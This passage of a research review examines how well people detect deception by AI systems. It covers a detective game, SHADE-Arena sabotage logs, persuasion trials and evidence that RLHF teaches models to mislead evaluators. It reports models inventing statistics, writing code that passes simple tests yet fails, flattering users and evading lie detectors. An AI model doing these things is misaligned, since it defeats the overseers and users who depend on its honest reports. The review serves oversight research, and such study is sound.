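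Players finished 415 games and picked the deceptive agent in 235 of them, or 56.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With this many games, the true rate is plausibly between 52% and 61%, so players were probably a little better than chance. This range assumes that the games were independent, but some people may have played more than once.

Accuracy was 59.9% in the email case, 55.4% in a case about stolen bank passwords, and 46.7% in a case where the deceptive agent also had to impersonate a superhero. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

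### Comparing the game with the standard experiment

The score of 56.6% looks slightly better than the 54% that people average when judging human senders, but the player has an easier task. The player compares two agents, knowing that exactly one is deceptive, instead of classifying a single statement.

Signal detection theory allows a fairer comparison. If a judge has no preference for either agent, and impressions of honest and deceptive agents follow bell curves with equal spread, then:

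share correct = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the standard bell curve into a proportion. The average rates for human senders gave a d′ of 0.20, which predicts 55.6% correct in a two-way choice. Bond and DePaulo reported a mean d′ of 0.24, which predicts 56.7%, almost exactly what the players achieved.

That match is partly luck, since the plausible range for the players' d′ is about 0.07 to 0.41. The players could also ask questions, which judges in the standard experiment usually cannot. Still, the result is not evidence that people are much better or worse at spotting a deceptive chatbot than a lying person.

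### The signs that players could have used

The deceptive agent wrote differently from the truthful one. Candussio and colleagues compared 2,269 answers:

| Feature | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Answers with a hedge, such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Question marks per answer | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Ellipses per answer | 0.004 | 0.024 |

The differences in length, hedging and question marks were statistically reliable, although the test treated answers from the same game as independent. The question marks matter mostly because they show where the agent responded to the player with a question instead of giving information.

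The researchers then fitted a simple statistical classifier to these four features. It correctly picked the deceptive agent in 75.6% of the games it had not been trained on. Returned questions were the most useful feature and length was the least useful, but always picking the agent with fewer words was still right in 60.8% of games.

Scarce evidence therefore cannot fully explain the players' low score. In lens model terms, the cues were informative enough to support much higher accuracy. Players seem to be about as accurate in this game as people are in studies of human lie detection, but the usual explanation for that level of accuracy may not apply here.

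However, the contrast with human senders is smaller than it first appears. The next table converts the main results to both kinds of task, using the same assumptions as before. The last row uses Hartwig and Bond's 2014 estimate of how well combined cues would identify new lies.

| Who or what is judging | Choosing one of two | Judging one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| People judging human senders | 57% | 55% |
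| People playing the game | 57% | 55% |
| Rule: accuse the agent with fewer words | 61% | 58% |
| Classifier using four features of the agents' answers | 76% | 69% |
| Equation combining cues to human lies | 75% | 68% |

The classifier outperforms the players by about as much as a fitted equation outperforms people judging human liars. Either people miss usable evidence from both AI and human senders, or the statistical methods have an unfair advantage in both cases.

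### Did the players ignore the evidence?

Candussio and colleagues interpret the gap of 19 percentage points as a sign that players missed the agent's style because they concentrated on what it claimed. That may be right, but the classifier had learned from hundreds of games labeled with the correct answer, while the players had no training and found out which agent was deceptive only after making their choice. Someone who had studied 300 finished games might also have learned to distrust an agent that answers with a question.

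The length rule has a similar problem. It needs no calculation, but a player would have to know beforehand that the deceptive agent tended to write less, and a newcomer could just as reasonably have guessed the opposite. The rule also beat the players by only four points.

Nobody measured which features influenced the players' choices. Players might have overlooked the hedges, or noticed them and decided that an honest agent would be more cautious. The low score is compatible with either explanation. Players who overlooked the hedges would need to pay more attention, while those who misread them would need different information.

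The signs may also be partly an artefact of the agent's instructions. In all three cases, the deceptive agent was told to "divert" when the detective asked certain questions, and answering with a question is an obvious way to do that. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise an agent following this instruction. When Asad and colleagues put models under pressure without telling them to lie, readers found the deceptive answers almost as confident as the others. A reader who learned from the game that deceptive AI hedges could be badly misled by such answers. The game also does not include training on human approval, which can make people accept more wrong answers.

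### Why questioning the agents did not help

People might expect a good interrogation to expose the deceptive agent. In the game, players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time, almost exactly the overall average. Their choice of questions made little difference either:

- In 65% of games, players put very similar questions to both agents. Players who chose correctly did this only slightly more than those who chose wrongly, and the difference could be chance.
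- In 43% of games, players asked about specific facts of the case, such as times or access logs. They were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% in other games.
- In 7% of games, players asked what the other agent would say, as in the riddle about two guards, one of whom always lies. They were right 57.1% of the time. The riddle's trick works only if the liar must lie every time, and this agent could choose.

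Players who asked about facts could check the answers only against the case file, which both agents also had. They could not open the email server's log.

Players were less accurate in games where they directly accused an agent, for example by telling it that it was lying. They made at least one such accusation in 37% of games and were right in 50.6% of those, compared with 60.2% of the rest. Candussio and colleagues suggest that these players had already made up their minds and gave the agent a chance to deny the accusation convincingly.

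They report no significance test for this difference. A simple calculation from their figures gives a p-value of about 0.06, so chance remains a reasonable explanation. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because players who had found nothing useful may have turned to accusations out of frustration. Accusations need further study before anyone advises against them.

The game also can't show whether people have a truth bias towards AI. Every player had to accuse one agent and clear the other, so players always judged 50% of the agents truthful. Every player was also told in the rules to expect deception.

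### Judging whole transcripts

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used a design closer to the standard experiment. People read a conversation or work log involving an AI assistant and answered yes or no to whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. The participants were online workers with experience of evaluating AI, and they could search the internet. The researchers removed the assistant's reasoning because they found it made detection too easy.

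The transcripts came from three earlier tests of AI deception. In *Hidden Agenda*, an assistant posed as a helpful tutor while trying to get the user to do something unsafe, such as click a suspicious link. In *Web of Lies*, it defended wrong answers to factual questions. In *SHADE-Arena*, an AI agent did an ordinary job, such as booking travel, while secretly trying to complete a harmful task.

| Test | Transcripts that were deceptive | Individual judges correct | Majority vote correct | GPT-5-mini correct |
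|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 64% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | 67% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | 67% | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |

The scores are based on 60 to 64 transcripts from each test, while the shares of deceptive transcripts are based on the full sets of 100 to 106. The human average of 54% is also for single judges, so the individual scores are the ones to compare with it.

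About two thirds of the transcripts in the first two tests were deceptive, so answering "suspicious" every time would score about 64% on Hidden Agenda and 67% on Web of Lies. The majority vote on Hidden Agenda is clearly above that level, but the 73.3% on Web of Lies may not be, because with only 60 transcripts the true figure could be anywhere from about 62% to 84%. The high share of deceptive transcripts also means that these scores don't on their own show that people detect deceptive AI far better than human lies, even though they look much higher.

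Accuracy alone also doesn't show how many honest transcripts the judges flagged. On Web of Lies, a judge who flagged 95% of the deceptive transcripts and 71% of the honest ones would score about 73%, and so would a judge who flagged 67% of the deceptive and 14% of the honest. The first judge would make an honest assistant almost unusable, while the second would rarely interfere with it. Without separate rates for deceptive and honest transcripts, nobody can calculate d′ or say whether the judges had a truth bias.

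### How the labels affect the scores

The researchers used a different rule in each test to decide which transcripts counted as deceptive. These differences help explain why the scores vary so much.

For Hidden Agenda, a transcript counted as deceptive if the original user had done what the assistant secretly wanted. To make the honest transcripts, the researchers kept the opening of a real conversation and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, write the rest without a hidden goal. The deceptive transcripts therefore contained an odd request, such as to run unreadable code, which the honest ones had no reason to include. A judge could do well by noticing that request, much as people notice a phishing email. Including an honest tutor that sometimes sent links would have made the comparison harder and more informative.

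Web of Lies took its deceptive transcripts from conversations in which a dishonest assistant had talked the original user out of a correct answer or greatly reduced the user's confidence in it, and its honest transcripts from conversations with honest assistants. Judges could look up the facts, so their score may partly measure how well they checked answers, a possibility that the standard experiment rules out.

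The SHADE-Arena rule creates a more serious problem because it may have labeled some failed attempts at a harmful task as honest. A transcript counted as deceptive if the agent completed both its ordinary job and the harmful task, and as honest if it completed only the job. A judge who correctly called a failed attempt suspicious would have been marked wrong.

Mislabelled transcripts alone probably don't explain a score of 43.8%, since always answering "suspicious" would have scored about 67% under the same labels. If the judges could not tell the two kinds of transcript apart, their score would mean they called only about a third of the transcripts suspicious. They seem to have accepted most of the agents' work as normal. A truth bias would produce this pattern, but so could lay people's failure to understand long technical logs.

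The kinds of mistake partly support the second explanation. Xu and colleagues found that people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while GPT-5-mini was better at noticing sabotage within routine operations. Subject knowledge may therefore matter more for judging AI work logs than for judging a stranger's honesty.

AI help did not reliably fix the problem. In one condition, GPT-5-mini divided each question into smaller tasks and passed the ones it was unsure about to people. The final answer was wrong on all 17 deception transcripts in this part of the study. The smaller tasks were about the conversation's subject, such as gardening advice, and none were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In another condition, people saw the model's two most likely answers. Across all the study's tasks, this raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right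 but did not reliably raise it when the model was wrong.

### Do deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones?

Most users never classify an assistant as honest or deceptive. They read its answer and may change their minds. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied this with 1,192 people in the United States in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*. Each participant rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" (1) to "definitely true" (5), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change the rating. About half of the feedback was deceptive, which participants learned only at the end. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

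A deceptive verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not clearly protect participants, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. People believed false headlines less when the explanation did not logically support the verdict.

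The explanations had few surface signs of deception. Danry and colleagues selected them for quality and found no significant difference between honest and deceptive ones in length, emotional tone, reading level or subjectivity. Looking for short, evasive answers like those in the detective game would not have helped readers.

The best-known result is that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the larger change doesn't show that deceptive explanations are better arguments. It may have occurred because ratings had more room to move away from what people already believed. If someone already believes a true headline, an honest system that confirms it can raise their rating only a little, but a deceptive system that contradicts it can lower the rating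 a lot.

The study's materials also call for some caution. One trivia example labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. This error does not affect the main results, which concern headlines.

### Assistants that are consistently wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, focused on cases where the assistant disagreed with the participant, so that participants had room to change their answers towards the assistant's. In four experiments, people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was correct. The first four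 conversations gave the adviser a record of being right or wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, 95% adopted the assistant's answer if it had always been right before, and 61% did so if it had always been wrong. These participants had started out unsure, so about 40% would have switched by chance. In the second experiment, participants never learned the correct answers, and the assistant's record made no difference: the assistant persuaded 90% of them after four correct answers and 89% after four false ones.

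The third experiment was a harder test because the assistant had to talk students out of a true belief. The last question was always one that they had answered correctly with great confidence. The experiment randomly assigned 420 students to conditions. Some had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint giving its answer.

| Share who adopted the false answer | Assistant had been right before | Assistant had been wrong before |
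|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, correct answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, correct answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

Seeing the correct answers taught people to distrust a bad assistant. It may also have made them more likely to accept a false answer from an assistant with a good record, since 67% did so, compared with 38% of people who had not seen the correct answers. Among people who had not seen them, the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

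People relied on outside evidence to find out they had been misled, as they do with ordinary lies. A chatbot user who never gets such evidence may keep trusting a source that is always wrong.

Participants were somewhat sensitive to the truth. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant disagreed with the participant and its record could not give the answer away. Participants adopted the assistant's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 71% when it was false. If adopting an answer counts as judging it truthful, this corresponds to a d′ of about 0.32 and a strong bias towards acceptance. People who had been 50% confident in their original answer adopted true answers only about 1 percentage point more often than false ones, but the gap was about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident. Some knowledge of the subject seems to help people resist a false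 argument. However, the comparison with lie detection is loose, because someone can adopt an answer without judging whether the adviser is honest.

The combined result also casts doubt on whether deception is generally more persuasive than honesty. When the assistant always started by disagreeing with people, true answers were at least as persuasive as false ones. This supports the idea that deceptive explanations changed people's minds more in the headline study mainly because they contradicted what people already believed.

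The conversations again contained signs that people could have used to detect deception. Assistants arguing for false answers used less mathematics, appealed less often to general principles, and more often acknowledged the other person's point before disagreeing. Flattery correlated with successful persuasion, but the experiments did not vary it, so it may not have been the cause.

People who knew that an assistant was unreliable couldn't tell why. After the first experiment, participants whose assistant had always been wrong rated honest mistakes and instructions to mislead almost equally as explanations, with averages of 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. The assistant had been instructed to mislead, and GPT-4.5 could have answered correctly. A judge may therefore be right to distrust an AI model but unable to say whether it is deceptive. This limitation matters more to an investigator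 than to an ordinary user.

### Does truth bias depend on the cost of an accusation?

Truth bias may be weaker when the sender is a machine. Some researchers, including ten Brinke and Köbis and their colleagues, have linked people's reluctance to call someone a liar to the social consequences. A false accusation can insult an honest person or end a friendship. Doubting a chatbot doesn't put a friendship at risk, so on this account people should find it easier to call its statements false.

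Truth-default theory predicts that truth bias will persist when people judge AI. Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, applies the theory to AI, starting with the example of students who used references that a model had invented. Users who believe by default don't suspect a lie in the first place, so removing the social awkwardness of accusing someone would change nothing.

The experiments on human senders suggest that the wish to avoid conflict with the sender explains at most part of people's tendency to believe. Politeness might help to explain why people in a conversation are more trusting than onlookers, but onlookers watching a recording also leaned towards belief, even though they risked no quarrel with the sender. They may have been following a habit from everyday life, and if so, they could apply it to machines too.

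The AI experiments give some support to the idea that people start out trusting. Participants relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversation, and their reliance fell mainly when they saw that it had been wrong. Jones and colleagues had expected them to begin cautiously and trust it more as it proved itself. This early reliance came despite instructions that warned participants the assistant might not always be correct and asked them to think critically. A general warning of this kind may be too weak to trigger suspicion, but the experiments had no unwarned group for comparison.

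High reliance isn't the same as truth bias, though. Participants may have followed the assistant because its arguments seemed good, and they submitted their answers privately, so they could reject its advice without confronting anyone. In the detective game, players accused an agent directly in 37% of games, which suggests that many people feel free to accuse a machine. But players were invited to do so, and there is no comparable figure for human suspects.

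Accusing a machine also creates extra work for the judge. A user who rejects a chatbot's summary has to read the original document, and a programmer who doubts a test report has to run the tests again. This work could keep people inclined to accept AI output even if they weren't worried about being polite or harming a relationship. On present evidence, truth bias towards AI may be weaker in open confrontation but will probably survive in routine use.

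### Separating the sender from the label

A direct test would show people identical statements and vary only whether they are labeled as coming from a human or an AI model. Any difference in truth judgments would then come from beliefs about the sender.

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues shows why this control matters. It compared GPT-5 with human advisers, both described only as "an advisor". Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI adviser 83% of the time and with the human one 65% of the time. The AI's messages were about four times as long and contained far more mathematics, so its success may have had little to do with its being AI. Although it wasn't labelled as AI, 94% of the people who talked to it correctly identified it.

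The people who talked to a human adviser offer a cleaner comparison, because about half of them wrongly thought their adviser was an AI. On the last question, their rate of agreement was 51%, close to the 47% among those who recognised that their adviser was human. All the messages came from people, so the main difference was what the reader believed. However, only 123 participants talked to a human adviser, so a real difference of nearly 20 points in either direction could have gone undetected. These beliefs were also not assigned at random, so an adviser who wrote more fluently might have been both more persuasive and more likely to seem artificial.

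Research on fact-checking has varied the source more directly. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, showed 291 US adults verdicts from a human or an AI fact-checker. Trust depended on two beliefs the system could bring to mind: that machines are more objective and precise than people, and that they lack human judgment. Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, made a similar comparison with 480 people and added a source that combined human and AI work.

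Trusting a fact-checker is different from judging whether a sender is lying, but the two opposing beliefs may affect both. An AI label could make a calculation seem more reliable and personal advice less so. The label might then raise truth bias in an experiment that used only calculations and lower it in one that used only personal advice.

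## What changes when outputs are trained on human approval

People who lie get little feedback because listeners often keep their doubts to themselves and many lies are discovered late or never. In the standard experiment, judges usually see only a recording, so the people recorded can't learn from the verdicts. Experimenters also don't select them for their success at fooling judges.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a *reward model* to predict which outputs people will prefer, then adjust the language model to score highly on it. If people sometimes approve false answers, this training strengthens whatever made those answers acceptable. The judges' habits therefore shape the model they are judging, which doesn't happen to the speakers in experiments on human lie detection.

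### How selection works against the judge

Imagine a model that gives false answers in two styles. Plain answers set out each step, and the judge catches 70% of the false ones. Polished answers run the steps together in confident prose, and the judge catches only 20%. At first, half of the false answers are in each style, so the judge catches:

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

Now suppose that each round of training multiplies the frequency of each style by its pass rate, which is 0.3 for plain false answers and 0.8 for polished ones. After one round:

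- plain share = (0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.27
- share caught = 0.27 × 0.7 + 0.73 × 0.2 = 0.34

| Rounds of training | Plain share of false answers | False answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 27.3% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 26.2% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 22.5% |

The judge applies the same standard in every round. If the judge also flags 20% of true answers throughout, sensitivity (d′) falls from 0.72 to 0.09. It falls because the model has stopped making the mistakes this judge could catch, but someone who saw only the last round might conclude that the judge was careless.

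A cue can also become a sign of falsehood. Suppose a model's answers are initially half true and half false, in both plain and polished styles. True answers contain no errors to find, so the judge approves 80% of them in either style, but the judge approves false answers more often when they are polished. At first, style is unrelated to truth. After three rounds, 5% of the plain answers are false, compared with 50% of the polished ones. A judge who takes polish as a sign of care would then trust the answers that are more likely to be false.

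In other cases, training removes a cue. If people dislike hedging in both true and false answers, the model will learn to hedge less in both, and hedging will no longer help anyone tell them apart.

In real training, unlike in this example, the reward model only approximates human preferences, and developers usually penalise changes that take the model far from its starting point. This penalty limits the selection, much as stopping after a few rounds would.

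### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, provided an early demonstration with human judges. They measured how often people accepted a model's outputs before and after training, using two tasks:

- **Reading.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was correct.
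- **Programming.** The model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and they could write their own tests and run the program.

For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and one that had learned from chatbot users' preferences between pairs of answers. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated their evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests.

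The main measure was the rate of *wrong approvals*, which are false or faulty outputs that a judge accepts as correct. Wen and colleagues call these false positives.

| Task and reward | Wrong approvals before training | Wrong approvals after training | Change in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
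| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The paper's summary gives the rises in wrong approvals as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, wrong approvals rose by about 60% on both tasks.

Several controls make other explanations less likely. Wen and colleagues calculated wrong approvals only for questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. Evaluators didn't know which version they were judging and never saw the same question twice. They tried at least as hard with the trained model, spending an average of 558 seconds on each of its programs, compared with 540 seconds before training. Most evaluators made more errors when judging the trained model (71% and 76% in the two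 reading setups, and 90% in programming). With only ten people judging programs, though, the increase in their individual error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049).

In the most informative control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, and evaluators judged a subset of 160 questions. Correctness improved, and wrong approvals rose much less than they had with the imperfect rewards. The earlier rise therefore seems to come from rewarding what looks right rather than from further training in general.

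### The signs that disappeared

Training removed some of the signs that evaluators had used to spot wrong answers, as their comments and tests show. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer sometimes defended one option at the start and the other at the end, and evaluators noticed. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

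Before training, faulty programs typically failed an evaluator's first test. After training, some passed every test the evaluator tried, including one that passed all four of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The trained model also wrote more complicated programs with fewer separate functions, which made errors harder to find by reading. It made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

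In lens model terms, the cues that people could use in a few minutes had become less informative. Running all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem, would still have caught the faulty programs. A low score after RLHF may therefore mean only that the easy checks no longer work.

### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found serious problems with the reading task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right. The language model received only the beginning of each passage, which was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. When the researchers repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

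They then rebuilt one of the two reading setups with a newer model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with a final accuracy of about 50% in the original setup. They also found no *reward hacking*, which here means that reward rises while correctness falls. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but reward hacking didn't return. The missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy, but other changes to the setup also mattered.

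Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so it is unknown whether the 28% of answers their improved model still got wrong were more or less convincing than before. They also did not retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of its problem descriptions had been cut short. A limit on the length of its programs may also have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

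According to the critics, the original team defended the missing information as realistic, since people with limited time can't check long texts either. The critics reply that the paper never mentions it. Both points have some merit. Many people who rate AI answers lack the time or documents to check them, but a developer would normally make sure the model itself could read the material it was asked about.

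The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than its title suggests, which is that training can make a model's errors more convincing to real people when the reward can't depend on the truth. It provides little evidence about how often this happens in well-run training, and the rises of 24 and 18 points should not serve as estimates for current commercial models. Chandna and colleagues accept the risk, and note that optimising for user feedback has already caused such problems in commercial systems.

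### Other evidence that approval and truth diverge

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF on four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading someone with literally true statements). After training, the share of responses given the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. All four kinds also became more common in a test built around a marketplace. These results show that the output changed, but not whether readers were worse at noticing misleading language.

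A model can also win approval by agreeing with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training on those preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. Readers have little reason to suspect an answer that confirms what they already believe, so a model can learn to avoid being doubted without getting better at arguing.

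The effect on hedging is less clear. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that people often choose a confident but slightly wrong response over a cautious and accurate one, so training should make models sound more certain. The increase in weasel words suggests the opposite, but raters may penalise "I don't know" while accepting vague phrases that commit the model to nothing. Anyone using hedging as a cue would need to measure admissions of ignorance and vagueness separately in the model concerned.

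### The wish to be believed

People who badly want to be believed tend to look slightly more deceptive. Training a model to be believed should have the opposite effect, because it makes the model less likely to produce the kinds of output that people doubted. A human liar would get a similar advantage only by trying thousands of versions of a lie, learning whether each was believed, and keeping the ones that worked.

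The results of Wen and colleagues fit this prediction, since people accepted more wrong answers after training. Problems with the reading task make the size of the increase uncertain, but even the flawed version shows the effect of rewarding plausibility alone. This finding about human senders is therefore more likely to reverse than to disappear.

The prediction applies to training, not to instructions. If a user tells a model to sound convincing, the model receives no verdicts to learn from. The instruction might make its answers more believable, or so insistent that readers become suspicious.

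### One sender, copied many times

Human senders differ in believability more than judges differ in skill. In an experiment with dozens of senders, obvious liars and convincing ones partly balance out. A trained model is closer to a single sender whom millions of people encounter, so its believability isn't balanced out in the same way.

Suppose a judge catches 70% of the lies that five people tell and 20% of the lies that five others tell. If all ten lie equally often, the judge catches 45% overall. If a model is as convincing as the second group, the same judge would catch only 20% of its lies across all its conversations. The average for human senders would overestimate how many of the model's lies the judge catches, even if the judge's skill and habits stayed the same.

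Copying also makes mistakes less independent. If one user accepts a false claim because the model's argument is persuasive, a colleague who reads the same argument may accept it too. Checking a separate source then helps more than asking that colleague for a second opinion.

Judges benefit from the uniformity of a model's copies, because a weakness found in one probably exists in the others. But developers can remove that weakness in the next version, and a different system prompt can change how the model writes. Knowledge about one model may therefore go out of date faster than knowledge about a person.

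### How convincing are current models?

The best recent evidence on whether AI can convince people comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a human or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again.

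The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, changed people's attitudes more than any group of human persuaders did. Their advantage was 8.2 points over ordinary online workers, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 4.6 over elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI average.

Ordinary feedback may also do little to make a person more persuasive. At first, the debaters had no information about how persuasive they had been. Forty-three of them then spent about eight hours with a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have written instead. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

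The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims correlated closely with persuasive effect, whether or not the claims were accurate.

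Participants also seemed almost unable to notice inaccuracy. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the participant's impression that the partner had "lied or made things up". This is an imperfect measure of lie detection, because a participant could notice a wrong claim and take it for an honest mistake. But it is a reason not to expect readers to reject false claims on their own.

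Persuasion differs from deception because a model can change someone's mind with accurate facts, and that person may be right to change it. The researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, not to mislead, and some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. The experiments didn't compare models before and after RLHF, so they can't show that training on approval produced the advantage. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

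### When approval rewards the truth

Training on approval can also make a model more honest, because people approve true answers more often than false ones as long as they can detect some errors. In the example of plain and polished answers, the share of true answers rises from 50% to 59%, 64% and 66% over three rounds. However, it cannot exceed two thirds, because people approve polished false answers as often as true ones.

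With better checks, training on approval produces more accurate answers. If the judge opened a record that exposed 95% of the false answers in either style, a single round of training would raise the share of true answers from 50% to 94%. In the rebuilt reading experiment, accuracy also improved greatly once the model and the reward model could both see the passage.

Rewarding correctness doesn't guarantee that true answers will be convincing, though. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only the correct choice in the reading task, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. In programming, the same kind of training made evaluators more confident and their confidence more accurate. Evaluators could test a program directly, but in the reading task they relied more on the model's explanation.

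Human approval is also becoming a smaller part of training as developers make more use of rewards that a computer can verify, according to *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026). This weakens the argument that current models must have learned to exploit human judges. But an automatic check can be as easy to satisfy as a hurried human judge. The programming reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, was an automatic check that used only two simple tests. No complete automatic check exists for advice, summaries or many factual reports.

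### Adding a lie detector to the training

Developers could also give the people who rate outputs a tool that flags possible lies. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this with a detector that read a model's internal activity. Each of the 65,000 examples had a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. The study replaced human raters with a formula that scored an undetected lie higher than the truth about 73% of the time but strongly penalised lies that the detector caught.

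When the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, the trained models were mostly honest. When it caught less than about 70%, one method, in which the model generated its own answers during training and learned which ones earned a reward, produced models that lied in over 85% of their answers and usually escaped detection. Models trained only on a fixed set of answers lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. A stronger penalty for moving away from an honest starting model also reduced lying.

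Undetected lies earned the highest reward in every version of the experiment, so the honest models stayed honest even though lying could have earned more reward. Either they rarely found a lie that would go undetected, or the penalty kept them close to their starting point. A more capable model might find such lies more easily.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this concern with models of up to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour). With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The drop is encouraging, but 14% is still too high for a user who relies on every answer. Part of that 14% came from how the model behaved before the final stage of training, so the figure doesn't measure learned evasion alone.

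The detectors worked less well on unfamiliar material. In one family of models, detectors trained on a different dataset from the one they were tested on flagged more than 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies. Both studies also used simulated raters and lies that contradicted information in the conversation. Neither shows how human raters would respond to a detector's warnings, or whether people would find the remaining lies convincing.

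The exact thresholds probably won't apply elsewhere, but they suggest why unaided human approval is risky. Before training, Wen and colleagues' evaluators caught 59% of the wrong reading answers in one setup and 70% of the faulty programs, both well below 90%. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate detector out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first one. The same precaution makes sense for cues that people use, because a sign of deception that raters have penalised may no longer be reliable in the finished model.

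## Testing a finding on AI output before relying on it

Even a well-argued prediction about AI output can be wrong, so anyone who plans to rely on one should test it with people judging the model in question. The test has seven steps. Suppose a software company wants to know whether the truth bias applies when its engineers read a coding assistant's reports that all tests passed.

### 1. State a prediction that could fail

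A usable prediction specifies the judges, the model, the measure and the result that would count against it. For example, the company could predict that its engineers will call more than 50% of the assistant's reports truthful when half of them are false. The claim that people trust AI too much is too vague to test because almost any result could fit it.

A prediction that AI and human senders give the same result also needs a margin, such as 5 percentage points. The whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie within that margin. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a small experiment will often miss a real one.

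In *Position*, a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) recommend stating in advance whether the evidence is meant to show what a model does, what effects its behaviour has, or why it behaves that way. An experiment with human judges can show that the assistant's reports mislead engineers, but not that the assistant intends to mislead them.

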